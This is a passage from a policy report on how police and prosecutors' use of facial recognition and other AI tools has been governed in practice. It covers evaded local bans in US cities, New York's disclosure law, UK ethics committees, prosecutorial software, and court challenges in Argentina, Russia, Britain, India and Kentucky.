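San Francisco police requested at least five searches for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None produced a match. The department said that the requests broke city law and that nobody had authorised them. The city imposed no penalty, and the department would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

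Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the internet. Austin officers had explicitly asked for six of the searches. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran them, so more than one person in Austin's department knew of the practice. Austin's council had also forbidden city staff to use information obtained from facial recognition, so the ban covered results from another department's searches. Clearview's terms forbade customers to share access, but the Leander officer got around this by pasting the results into emails.

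These numbers are small, but they are minimums. If San Francisco's police really obtained only five searches in about four years, most officers obeyed the ban most of the time, and it prevented a great many searches. But Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said that police commonly sent pictures of suspects to neighbouring forces, which could run a search and send back a name without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The director of a regional intelligence centre told MacMillan that his analysts pass on any lead they find, whatever the receiving force's policy.

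A police force banned from using facial recognition can still get it through a nearby force that has the software. When Pittsburgh passed its own ban in 2020, a city councillor called it "window dressing" because the city's police could still get facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania.

### New Orleans

New Orleans police ignored a ban on facial recognition for years, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). In 2022 the city council replaced the ban with conditions. Police could use facial recognition only to look for a specific suspect in a violent crime. They had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match, and then report the search to the council. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the original draft also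 required a judge's approval, but the council removed this after the criminal court judges objected that they first needed to understand the technology better.

Within months, New Orleans police were using a different system, operated by Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer. The non-profit had fitted more than 200 cameras with live facial recognition, and an app sent matches straight to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) links the network to dozens of arrests from early 2023, at least four of them for non-violent offences only. The police left all these cases out of their compulsory reports to the council.

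The lawful procedure was slow and seldom worked. According to the department's records, it had helped in only one case that led to an arrest since October 2022. Project NOLA claimed 34 arrests, though nobody can verify the figure. An officer who wanted results had good reason to prefer the app, and the council could not tell that officers were using it because it relied on the police to report their use.

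The ordinance eventually had an effect. A police captain reviewing the alerts identified them as a possible problem, and in April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they complied with the law. She wrote that she did not want to lose cases against violent criminals over breaches of the ordinance. This is the best example of a written rule helping someone inside a police force to object. However, the ordinance was a binding law, and the newspaper had been requesting records about the alerts since February, so it is impossible to tell whether the captain's review would have been enough by itself.

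During the pause, Project NOLA's staff continued to receive the alerts and pass locations to police by phone, text and email. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reports that Project NOLA's founder was still sending the department what he called "unsolicited" tips in December 2025. The city's chief prosecutor argued that such a tip is no different from a neighbour calling about something she saw from her window. A council member proposed an ordinance to regulate the arrangement but later withdrew it, and nobody has had to decide whether police may act on a private group's live scan.

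### Disclosure in New York

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies and the department's inspector general to audit those policies every year. The act does not forbid the technologies.

In the first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector general pointed out that drones, surveillance towers and social media software let police observe political activity as well as crime. The policies the police had published were very general. One passage stated only that other government agencies could have limited access to police systems, case by case, under written agreements. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it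 deploys*, the inspector general accepted that this satisfied the letter of the law but found that it did not tell the public specifically who could see the data.

Later reviews found much the same. The NYC Department of Investigation recorded in its next audit that the NYPD introduced five more surveillance technologies in 2023, including two robots and a device for tracking cars by GPS. At a council hearing in February 2025, council member Yusef Salaam complained that the policies were still vague, that the police covered several technologies with one policy, and that they had not acted on some recommendations (recording in citymeetings.nyc, *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act*, 2025).

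The department's gang database shows how slowly a vague policy changes. The inspector general made 17 recommendations about it in 2023, and the police accepted 11. In October 2025 the inspector general was still asking the police to explain what evidence puts someone in the database and to name the outside bodies that may receive the information. It had made a similar complaint about data sharing nearly three years earlier. The police then accepted 13 further recommendations. The NYC Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) lists only two reports issued in 2025, on the gang database and on social media, so the inspector general appears to have missed a year of the POST Act audits.

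New York City's wider rules on AI have similar gaps. The state comptroller, who audits public spending, found in 2026 that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. Some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, and it relied on agencies to report their own tools. It still had no complete list of the AI in use, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A new office to examine the city's algorithms was due by June, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond six budgeted posts.

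San Francisco's disclosure law produced better information because it requires police to report each year how they used surveillance technology, not only what their policy is. The five banned searches became public through these reports. New Orleans also required reports on individual searches, but the police left out the awkward ones. Reporting each use helps most when an outsider can compare the report with arrest files or the supplier's logs.

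The POST Act does not let the inspector general or the council reject a technology, so it could restrain police only by embarrassing them. If a force in New York, with a daily press and an inspector general, can satisfy a disclosure law with general statements, a force that voluntarily follows UNICRI's advice on transparency can easily do the same.

### "Only a lead"

Most American forces that use facial recognition have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead, and that officers must find other evidence before arresting anyone. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on 23 departments with records detailed enough to check. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policy.

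Officers can easily break the rule without noticing. They may count a witness who picks the same face from a line-up as independent evidence, a mistake INCLO's principles are meant to prevent. Police reports also often omit the match, so a supervisor reading the file has no reason to ask what other evidence there was. When Leander's police sent one set of photographs to Austin, the officer there replied, "That's him!"

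Detroit's civilian police board tightened the city's facial recognition rule in 2019, limiting use to serious crimes and confirming that a match was only a lead. Even so, in February 2023 officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case.

Detroit agreed to stronger rules to settle a lawsuit over an earlier mistake. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he did not commit. In the settlement of June 2024, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a line-up. It also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms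 for four years.

Much of the settlement's wording resembles the policy Detroit already had. But the settlement also let Williams's lawyers take the city back to court if the police broke the rules, and it required officers to reopen old files. The city kept the software and police can still run searches, but the settlement changed how they may use a match.

### Committees and checklists in Britain

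Britain has relied more on advice. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), police chiefs issued an AI playbook and a responsible AI checklist in 2025. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) reports that several forces were already taking their data analysis tools to independent ethics committees before using them. These arrangements are the closest parallel to the Toolkit, although British police also face active courts and a data protection regulator.

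West Midlands Police has the best-known committee. Its members are outside experts who advise the chief constable and the elected police commissioner, and it publishes its papers. In 2020 it considered software meant to predict who would commit a first offence with a knife or gun within two years. The developers had reported that up to 75 per cent of the software's predictions for the West Midlands were right, but after they corrected a coding error, the figure fell below 20 per cent. The committee refused to support continuing the project in that form, and police never used the software on real people.

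This is a success, although the developers found the error themselves. The committee made them explain it to people with no stake in the project and published the papers from which journalists learned about it. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend a committee that could do the same if it had outside members and published its papers, but they require neither.

Durham's police stopped using their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for a different reason. From 2016 it sorted people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, to help officers decide who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court. The police assessed more than 12,000 people with it over about five years, then gave it up because, they said, it took too many resources to keep refreshing the model while meeting the legal and ethical requirements. The rules worked here by increasing the resources needed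 to run the tool properly. A force that nobody inspects could have saved those resources by leaving the model unchanged, as Chicago's police did for more than two years.

Cost also determined whether British police kept PredPol. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* notes that the Kent and London forces both used it and later dropped it. Kent, which was paying about £100,000 a year, said it was hard to show that the forecasts had reduced crime. The same paper questions whether individual forces have the skills to check software for racial bias, which British law requires them to do.

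Outside criticism that nobody could enforce achieved less. In October 2022 researchers at the University of Cambridge audited three uses of facial recognition by the police in London and South Wales. They concluded that all three failed to meet minimum legal and ethical standards, partly because the forces had published too little for anyone to check, and called for police to stop using the technology in public places. Both forces continued, and London's police later used live facial recognition far more often. The forces disputed the criticism and improved some of their documents, but nobody could require them to pass the audit before the next deployment.

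### When there is nothing to approve

Committees and checklists are useful when a force buys or builds a system, because somebody has to sign off on it. Many newer tools skip this stage. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that police guidance, including the Toolkit, assumes software built for one task. Developing a face-matching program requires a defined task, labelled data and specialist staff, and produces an error rate that someone can audit. The expense keeps the number of systems small enough for reviewers to keep up. With a general-purpose language model, staff can create a new use just by typing an instruction.

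Relins and Birks also doubt that accuracy scores and officer review are adequate safeguards. A summary of a witness statement can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true, so no single score shows whether it is accurate. The officer who is supposed to check it may miss problems because the text is fluent and looks finished. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of these models until there is better evidence and an independent national body to judge it.

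They slightly overstate how hard it is to measure what AI summaries leave out. A force could take 200 interviews, have detectives and the model summarise each one, and count the important facts that each version missed. Few forces have tried this. It would be laborious, and their stronger point is that the result might not hold for another force or another kind of interview. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025) counts 58 AI tools, about a quarter of which generate content, and finds that evaluation of the generative ones is still limited, apart from a trial in Hertfordshire.

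West Midlands Police has also had a failure with AI. In late 2025 the force supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Its intelligence report cited trouble at an earlier match in London that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that his force did not use AI, then admitted in January 2026 that the invented match had come from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. He retired within days. An ethics committee that reviews projects would not ordinarily see a question that an officer types into an office assistant. Members of parliament and journalists exposed the error because they could question the chief constable in public and check a list of football fixtures.

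### What court supervision achieved

Among these cases, the most forceful rule on an American police department does not concern AI. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that New York's police were stopping and searching people unconstitutionally, and appointed an independent monitor. The monitor required at least 90 per cent of stops, frisks and searches by the specialised units, which patrol high-crime areas, to be lawful by the end of 2025. Amsterdam News (2026) reports the results.

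| | Lawful stops | Lawful frisks | Lawful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised units, 2025 | 83% | 69% | 62% |
| Patrol and other units, 2025 | 94% | 83% | 79% |
| Target for the end of 2025 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The department also breached court orders by failing to audit the stops one of the specialised units made between 2023 and March 2026. So after twelve years of federal court supervision with numerical targets, the units most likely to break the rules still complied only partly.

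The figures on self-assessment matter even more for AI. In the first half of 2025, the sergeants and lieutenants who review stops judged 99 per cent of them lawful, along with 95 per cent of frisks and 94 per cent of searches. In that period, the monitor and the department's own quality assurance section each found substantial non-compliance. These supervisors work with the officers they assess, and under the Toolkit a project team similarly scores the risks of its own system. The quality assurance section's results suggest that an internal check can be honest if the people who do it are separate enough from the work.

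Without the monitor, nobody outside the department would know that the supervisors' figures were wrong. Court supervision did not ensure compliance, but it produced reliable figures that a city council or a newspaper can use.

The rules that changed what police did were backed by pressure the police could not ignore. In Detroit, that pressure came from a lawsuit, a payment and a court that can enforce the settlement. Chicago's police stopped scoring people when the federal grant ended, and forces in Kent and Durham stopped when their tools were no longer worth the money or the work. Kirkpatrick feared losing prosecutions. The main exception is the West Midlands committee, which could only advise, but the project it dealt with had already failed its own test.

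### Community policing in six countries

These examples come from rich countries. The best evidence on whether outsiders can reform police in poorer ones is a set of experiments on community policing, in which officers hold public meetings, patrol on foot and work with residents on local problems. Graeme Blair and colleagues worked with police agencies in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda, and published the results in *Science* in 2021. Each agency adapted community policing to local conditions, and the researchers randomly chose which areas received it. They compared crime, residents' trust in the police and officers' attitudes between these areas and the rest.

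The reform did not reduce crime, and it largely failed to improve relations between police and residents. The agencies carried it out unevenly. Blair and colleagues identified three obstacles: police leaders did not make the reform a priority, officers moved to new posts before it took hold, and the police lacked the resources to act on what residents told them. They suggested that the police may need structural changes before such reforms can work.

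All three obstacles could affect AI-POL. The programme concentrates on police chiefs, who may move on, and a readiness assessment is of little use to a successor who has never read it. A force with too few staff to follow up burglary complaints is also unlikely to have enough to audit a face-matching system. Of the countries in the experiments, Brazil is also in AI-POL and the Philippines is in CT TECH+, but the experiments took place in particular local areas, not in the agencies that now receive AI guidance.

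The comparison has limits. Community policing depends on thousands of officers changing their daily work, whereas a minister or police chief can refuse to buy a system with one decision, so a rule about purchases may be easier to follow than a rule about behaviour. But community policing required extra effort from officers, while rules on AI can require them to give up a tool they find useful, as officers in Austin and New Orleans found theirs. The community policing agencies had also volunteered and had researchers watching them, so their conditions were at least as favourable as those of the Toolkit.

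The suggestion that structural change must come first is an inference from the failure of community policing in the experiments. None of them included an area where the government had first made such a change, for example by creating an independent regulator, so they did not test whether community policing would have succeeded there.

### Where oversight is weak

Officers in San Francisco and New Orleans got around laws their own cities had passed, so voluntary principles will probably restrain police even less in countries where the courts and the press are weaker. In every American case, someone could obtain the records, and the chief or the mayor had reason to fear what they would show. Even so, the usual consequence was an internal department review.

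The comparison may understate the difficulty, because only breaches that become public can be counted. Records requests exposed the searches in Austin, and a compulsory report exposed those in San Francisco. In Oman or Kazakhstan, the same conduct would probably never become public, and a donor might take the absence of reports as a sign that its guidance was working.

A rule could, however, be easier to impose in Kazakhstan than in the United States. American police can get around rules partly because the country has thousands of separate forces, and one of them nearly always has the software that another has given up. Kazakhstan's police answer to a single interior ministry, which could end a practice everywhere with one order if the minister wanted it obeyed. But central control also makes it easier to waive the rule for a protest, because nobody outside the ministry would have to agree.

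A better defense of written standards is that people can invoke even a rule that police break. San Francisco's reporting law let Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, show that the police had broken the ban and demand stronger penalties. Kirkpatrick relied on the ordinance when she ordered the alerts to stop. In India, where the checks are less reliable, Rahim's petition against face scanning at Jantar Mantar relies on the narrow purpose that he says police once gave for the software, but the scanning went on while the case was pending.

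A lawyer could use the Toolkit in the same way. But because it is voluntary, a judge could treat its rule on legal basis as evidence of good practice, not as a duty. The lawyer would also need to know what the police had bought and how they had scored the risks, and an outsider may have no way to find that out.

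## Whether prosecutors and judges catch misuse

To hold police to the Toolkit, or to any other rule, a lawyer needs a prosecutor or judge who will act on it. Prosecutors usually get the first chance. If a file shows that a camera picked out the accused, a prosecutor can ask for the image, the match score and the other evidence, and drop the case if there is no other evidence. This takes little effort and can free an innocent person months before a trial.

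### How independent prosecutors are

The check works only if the prosecutor learns of the match, which American police reports often omit, and is free to refuse the case.

Prosecutors' independence from the police varies widely among the five AI-POL countries. Brazil's constitution makes prosecutors independent and has them supervise the police. In Kazakhstan, a prosecutor has to approve major police decisions, such as naming someone as a suspect, but the prosecutor general answers to the president. Indian police decide whether to send a case to court, and a prosecutor generally takes over only afterwards. In Nigeria, police officers who are lawyers prosecute many police cases, so the prosecutor may be a colleague of the officer who ran the search. Oman's public prosecution is part of the judicial system, and the sultan chairs that system's supreme council.

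The Toolkit gives prosecutors little help with catching misuse. INTERPOL and UNICRI write that they did not design it primarily for prosecutors, though it may be useful when prosecutors carry out police functions. Those functions do not include deciding whether to charge someone.

### Prosecutors' own software

Prosecutors also use AI themselves. The risk depends largely on whether the software prepares a text or recommends what should happen to a person.

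The best-known drafting system is Prometea, which the prosecution service of the city of Buenos Aires developed with the University of Buenos Aires from 2017. The software compares a case with earlier rulings and drafts a legal opinion, which a prosecutor edits and signs. Its developers, assessing their own product, reported that it predicted the outcome correctly in 96 per cent of cases and cut the time needed for a thousand housing claims from 174 days to 45. Housing claims suit the software because the same few facts decide most of them. A criminal trial with conflicting testimony would be much harder.

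Brazilian prosecutors' offices use language models to summarise files and prepare drafts. Kazakhstan's prosecutors, who already work with electronic criminal files, have promoted AI assistants that draft documents for investigators. Officials emphasise the time such tools save, but outsiders cannot tell from this how often a draft left out a fact in the accused's favour. A prosecutor can check a draft against the file, though, and the defence can answer it in court.

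Colombia's prosecution service has used IBM software, under the name Fiscal Watson, to search criminal complaints for similar methods and link cases that separate offices were investigating. KeyCrime in Milan has a similar purpose. A false link can waste an investigator's time. It can also make one accusation look like part of a series, and a judge is more likely to detain someone who appears to be a repeat offender.

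The same service built a riskier tool, PRISMA, which estimates a suspect's likelihood of reoffending from past contacts with police, prosecutors and prisons. Prosecutors were meant to use the score when deciding whether to ask a judge for pretrial detention. It is unclear how often they have relied on it.

An invented example shows how such a score can mislead. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 suspects would commit another crime if released, and the software flags 70 per cent of those 200 and 20 per cent of the other 800. It flags 140 people who would reoffend and 160 who would not, so more than half of the people it flags would not have reoffended. If a judge detains all 300, the error is hard to discover because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

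Shanghai's System 206, which police, prosecutors and courts share, compares each case file with the evidence normally required for the offence and flags gaps and contradictions. This could protect a suspect whose confession has no supporting evidence. But the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2021 that prosecutors could also use the system to assess the grounds for arrest and how dangerous a suspect was.

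The newspaper also described a program, tested by prosecutors in Shanghai's Pudong district, that could propose charges for eight common offences with more than 97 per cent accuracy. Its developers had trained it on over 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. One of the eight offences was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague charge that the authorities often use against critics. Chinese courts convict more than 99 per cent of defendants, so the program had hardly any acquittals to learn from. Its accuracy figure probably measures how well it imitates prosecutors, and is weak evidence that they were right to bring the charges.

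### Guidance and the duty to disclose

Most professional standards for prosecutors are older than these tools but still apply to their use. Under standards the International Association of Prosecutors (IAP) adopted in 1999, a prosecutor should proceed only with evidence reasonably believed to be reliable and admissible. The IAP and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published a joint guide to the prosecutor's role in 2014. In the same year, the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors, which advises the Council of Europe, set out similar duties in its Rome Charter. A prosecutor who followed any of these would refuse a case that rested on a face match alone.

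The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice issued an ethical charter on AI in 2018, and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published AI guidelines for courts and tribunals in 2025.

| Guidance | Legal force | What the defence should receive |
|---|---|---|
| IAP standards, 1999 | Professional standard that a national service may adopt | Relevant information, whether it helps or harms the accused, as soon as reasonably possible |
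| UNODC and IAP guide, 2014 | Advice | Explains the same duty to disclose |
| Rome Charter, 2014 | Advice to Council of Europe states | A fair balance between prosecution and defence |
| Council of Europe charter, 2018 | Voluntary | Notice that AI has processed the case, and a chance to object |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary | Openness about a court's use of AI, and a way to contest the result |

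These texts are too general to settle whether the defence may see the candidate list from a face search. They have also reached few of the people they concern. In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other court staff in 96 countries, 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent had received training or guidelines from their institution.

The binding duty comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that all the AI-POL states except Oman have joined. It guarantees the accused adequate facilities to prepare a defence. The UN committee that monitors the treaty interprets this to include access to all the material the prosecution plans to use and anything that might clear the accused. A candidate list on which another man scored higher than the accused should qualify, but the committee cannot order a local court to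 release it.

Some countries have made their own rules binding. In Brazil, a 2025 resolution by the National Council of Justice bars judges from basing decisions on software that uses personal traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime or reoffend. The resolution doesn't cover prosecutors, so a prosecutor could still consult such software before deciding what to ask the judge for.

Defence lawyers have obtained more detail through litigation. In *New Jersey v Arteaga*, an appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the facial recognition software, including its error rates, according to MPD Argentina's *Nuevas tecnologías y derecho* (2023), a digest of such cases from the country's public defenders. In Ohio, police allegedly kept their use of the technology secret. A trial judge ruled against the prosecution, and civil liberties groups and defence lawyers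 want an appeal court to uphold the decision, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns*. They filed their brief, NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), in April. In both cases, the defence first had to discover that police had run a search.

### Buenos Aires: two lists and an inspection

Buenos Aires is the fullest example of judges finding misuse themselves. The city introduced live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. Police could search only for people on the national list of fugitives (CONARC) or people named in a court order. That year they held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery in another city because someone had put his identity number on a warrant for a man with the same name.

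Of the 1,648 people police detained, 141 (about one in twelve) had no warrant against them, according to the claimants' count in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023). As Ibarrola's case shows, a bad entry on the list could lead to such a detention even if the software matched the face correctly.

The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, filed an *amparo*, a fast lawsuit to protect constitutional rights, in 2020. It challenged both the ministerial order that created the system and the law that later added it to the city's security act, according to the first-instance judgment, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022). The human rights organisation CELS joined the case. Because the claim was collective, the groups did not have to find someone who could prove that a camera had scanned them.

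The judge, Andrés Gallardo, inspected the police monitoring centre. He obtained the list of fugitives, then asked the national identity registry whose biometric data it had passed to the city. The registry reported almost 10 million queries on 7.5 million people, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed* (2023). That number of people is more than twice the city's population. The people whose data the city could access included politicians, trade unionists, judges and journalists, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*.

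These queries do not prove that cameras looked for 7.5 million faces, because the city could obtain a photograph without putting it on a watchlist. However, CELS reports that the city used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. In July 2022 an expert report also found that the city had broken the law limiting whom it could search for.

Gallardo did not need the source code or a test of the software's accuracy. He could compare lists from two other bodies, and the police did not control the registry's record of their queries. Written rules had not prevented the misuse. Federal prosecutors noted in a 2023 resolution that the city was supposed to destroy registry data it no longer needed, with a registry official present to sign a record of the destruction (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2023).

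In April 2022 Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system. The city said the system was not running, but he reasoned that it could restart. The order stemmed from the detention of a woman who should not have been on the list, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*. In July the city's highest court granted the government's request to remove him from the case and upheld its challenge to his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022).

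The case continued because another judge, Elena Liberatori, took it over. In September she ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. On 28 April 2023 the appeal court upheld her ruling, rejecting appeals from the city government and from the public prosecutor's office, which had defended the police system.

The appeal court allowed the city to restart its facial recognition system once oversight bodies are working, investigators have checked whether it affects some groups more than others, and the public has been told how it operates. Costa's *Sistema de reconocimiento facial de prófugos* points out that the court did not examine how the city bought the software or the professional secrecy involved.

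*Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that the city's system was still off at the end of 2025, while several provinces were adopting similar ones. But five months after the appeal ruling, the city government drew up a procedure for a tool with a similar name that supplies biometric data on wanted people (Gobierno de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, *Gestión de la Herramienta del Sistema de Identificación de Prófugos (SIP)*, 2023). City security officials verify each court request and approve or reject it, so the check is still internal.

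Argentina's national government has expanded surveillance mostly by decree and ministerial resolution, according to Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026). Between 2024 and 2025 its security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology, including a licence for Clearview AI. The city has also bought more cameras and new facial recognition tools. The judgment stopped one system but did not bind the national police or the provinces.

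### Moscow: a judgment without effect

The European Court of Human Rights had much less information in *Glukhin v Russia*, which is also in MPD Argentina's digest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of this on Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating alone without notifying the authorities.

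Glukhin believed that police had used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the metro's cameras, but he could not prove it. The government neither admitted nor denied it, and Russian law did not require police to record such searches or to let anyone see the records.

In July 2023 the European Court accepted his account because the missing records made it very difficult for him to prove, and the police had offered no other explanation for identifying him so quickly. It ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages. It found that Russia could not justify using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who posed no danger. The court's reasoning about the missing records is useful to claimants elsewhere, because a government does not necessarily win by keeping no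 logs.

But by then Russia had left the European human rights system and passed a law against carrying out the court's recent judgments, and Moscow kept its cameras. In March 2024 police detained people who had attended the funeral of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and rights groups reported that cameras had helped identify them. Russian judges were unlikely to intervene, as they had already rejected activist Alyona Popova's challenge to the city's facial recognition.

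### Cardiff: a police force that complied

South Wales Police gave Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, much of the information he needed to challenge its use of live facial recognition. The force had announced its trials, so he knew that cameras had been in use when he went Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and when he protested outside an arms fair in 2018. It had deleted the faces that matched nobody, so no record of his remained, but it did not dispute that he had probably been scanned.

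Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had refused to describe its training data because the information was commercially confidential. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police from their own duty to check for bias.

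The court rejected the claim that the scans were disproportionate because it judged their effect on Bridges to be small, which limits the ruling's value to critics who hope judges will end live facial recognition. South Wales Police did not appeal. They stopped the trials, rewrote their policies and later resumed scanning. The judgment changed the conditions for using the cameras because the police chose to accept it and because a regulator, journalists and campaigners could see whether they complied.

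### India: the wait for a ruling

The Indian Supreme Court's November order on scanning at protest sites was a notice, which requires the other side to respond but decides nothing. During the hearing, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what counts as a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in a public place, Jain reports. A scan may be closer to asking everyone at a protest for identification than to looking at them, because an officer who merely sees a stranger does not learn the person's name and police record. If the judges treat a scan as a faster way of looking at people, the police will need little justification. The Court's 2017 privacy judgment helps the challengers because it rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by going out in public.

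The Court is also dealing with the petition from the opposition member of parliament A. A. Rahim (*A.A. Rahim M.P. v. Union of India*; Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear MP's Plea*). In August the judges joined it to earlier petitions on the same issue. Rahim's lawyer told them that private companies were storing data taken from protesters without permission. According to The Pioneer, Rahim wants the authorities to disclose the technology, databases and suppliers involved, and to let people see and delete their data.

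Disclosure could matter as much as the constitutional ruling. The police have told the Court how many people their system identified, and an order like Gallardo's could show whether everyone on the watchlist belonged there. The challengers have one advantage over Glukhin because the police admit using the technology. But the students' July protest was over before the Court agreed to hear Rahim, and a judgment years later will not help people who stay away from the next protest out of fear.

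### Kentucky: what the judge was not told

A Kentucky case shows that a judge's approval may be a weak safeguard if the police leave out facts. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, once he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

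On 6 November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not establish that he is liable.

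Meredith saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The officer who sought the warrant decided what the judge would see. Osorio's complaint also states that police department policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. If he is right, a written policy, a judge and a prosecutor all failed to keep him out of jail, and the mistake was corrected only after he proved he was somewhere else. Someone without an alibi, or without a lawyer to present it, might have been convicted.

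### What the judges depended on

In each case, judges relied on a claimant who knew enough to sue, some evidence of what the police had done, and a government willing to obey the ruling.

| Case | How the claimant knew | Evidence before the court | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | The city had announced the system | Registry queries, the fugitive list, an inspection and an expert report | The system stayed off; the city and other authorities bought new tools |
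| *Glukhin* | He suspected it from the speed of his arrest | No logs; the court drew its own conclusion from their absence | Russia ignored the judgment |
| *Bridges* | The police announced the trials | Police policies and assessments | The force revised its rules and resumed |
| India | The cameras and van were visible | A police affidavit and replies to information requests | No ruling yet |
| Kentucky | The police arrested him | His alibi and the account given to obtain a warrant | The suit continues |

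Few people in the weakest AI-POL states could meet all three conditions. Nigerians can sue their government in the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In 2024 the court ruled that Nigeria had violated protesters' rights at the Lekki toll gate, but Nigerian governments have often failed to carry out its judgments. Kazakhs can complain to the UN committee that monitors the civil rights treaty, but the committee cannot enforce its findings. Omanis cannot use either route.

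A donor cannot supply an independent judge, but it could insist that a separate body keep a copy of every search, as the Argentine registry did. Police could still refuse to show the copy to a court, but they would find it much harder to delete. A judge willing to act, or one who took office years later, would then have a record to examine.

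## Whether other suppliers step in when one holds back

A police force that dislikes such a condition may look for another partner. Many officials and vendors cite this possibility to argue against setting conditions at all. They say that if INTERPOL, the EU or a Western company holds back, someone else will provide the same tools with less scrutiny.

This argument combines two claims, that other suppliers will step in and that their tools will do more harm. Suppose a funder leaves ten countries, and the police in eight of them get the same tool elsewhere. If the tool is equally harmful whoever supplies it, leaving cuts the harm by a fifth. Leaving increases the harm only if the replacement does more than 1.25 times as much harm as the original, since 8 × 1.25 = 10. This calculation ignores any crimes the tool helps to solve. The argument also depends on the funder's conditions having prevented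 some harm, because otherwise the replacement is unlikely to be much worse.

### Who sells to whom

Replacement suppliers are easy to find. Feldstein (2022), in *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, counted 97 countries with AI for facial recognition, city-wide sensor networks, data-driven policing or social media monitoring, including 52 democracies. In his first index, from 2019, Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, according to BRINK's *Chinese Surveillance Technology Is Spreading Around the World*. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objects that AI cameras were far more widely available than the index suggested, which would make replacements even easier to find. But Feldstein did not separate lawful from unlawful uses, so readers cannot tell from his counts which suppliers' tools do more harm.

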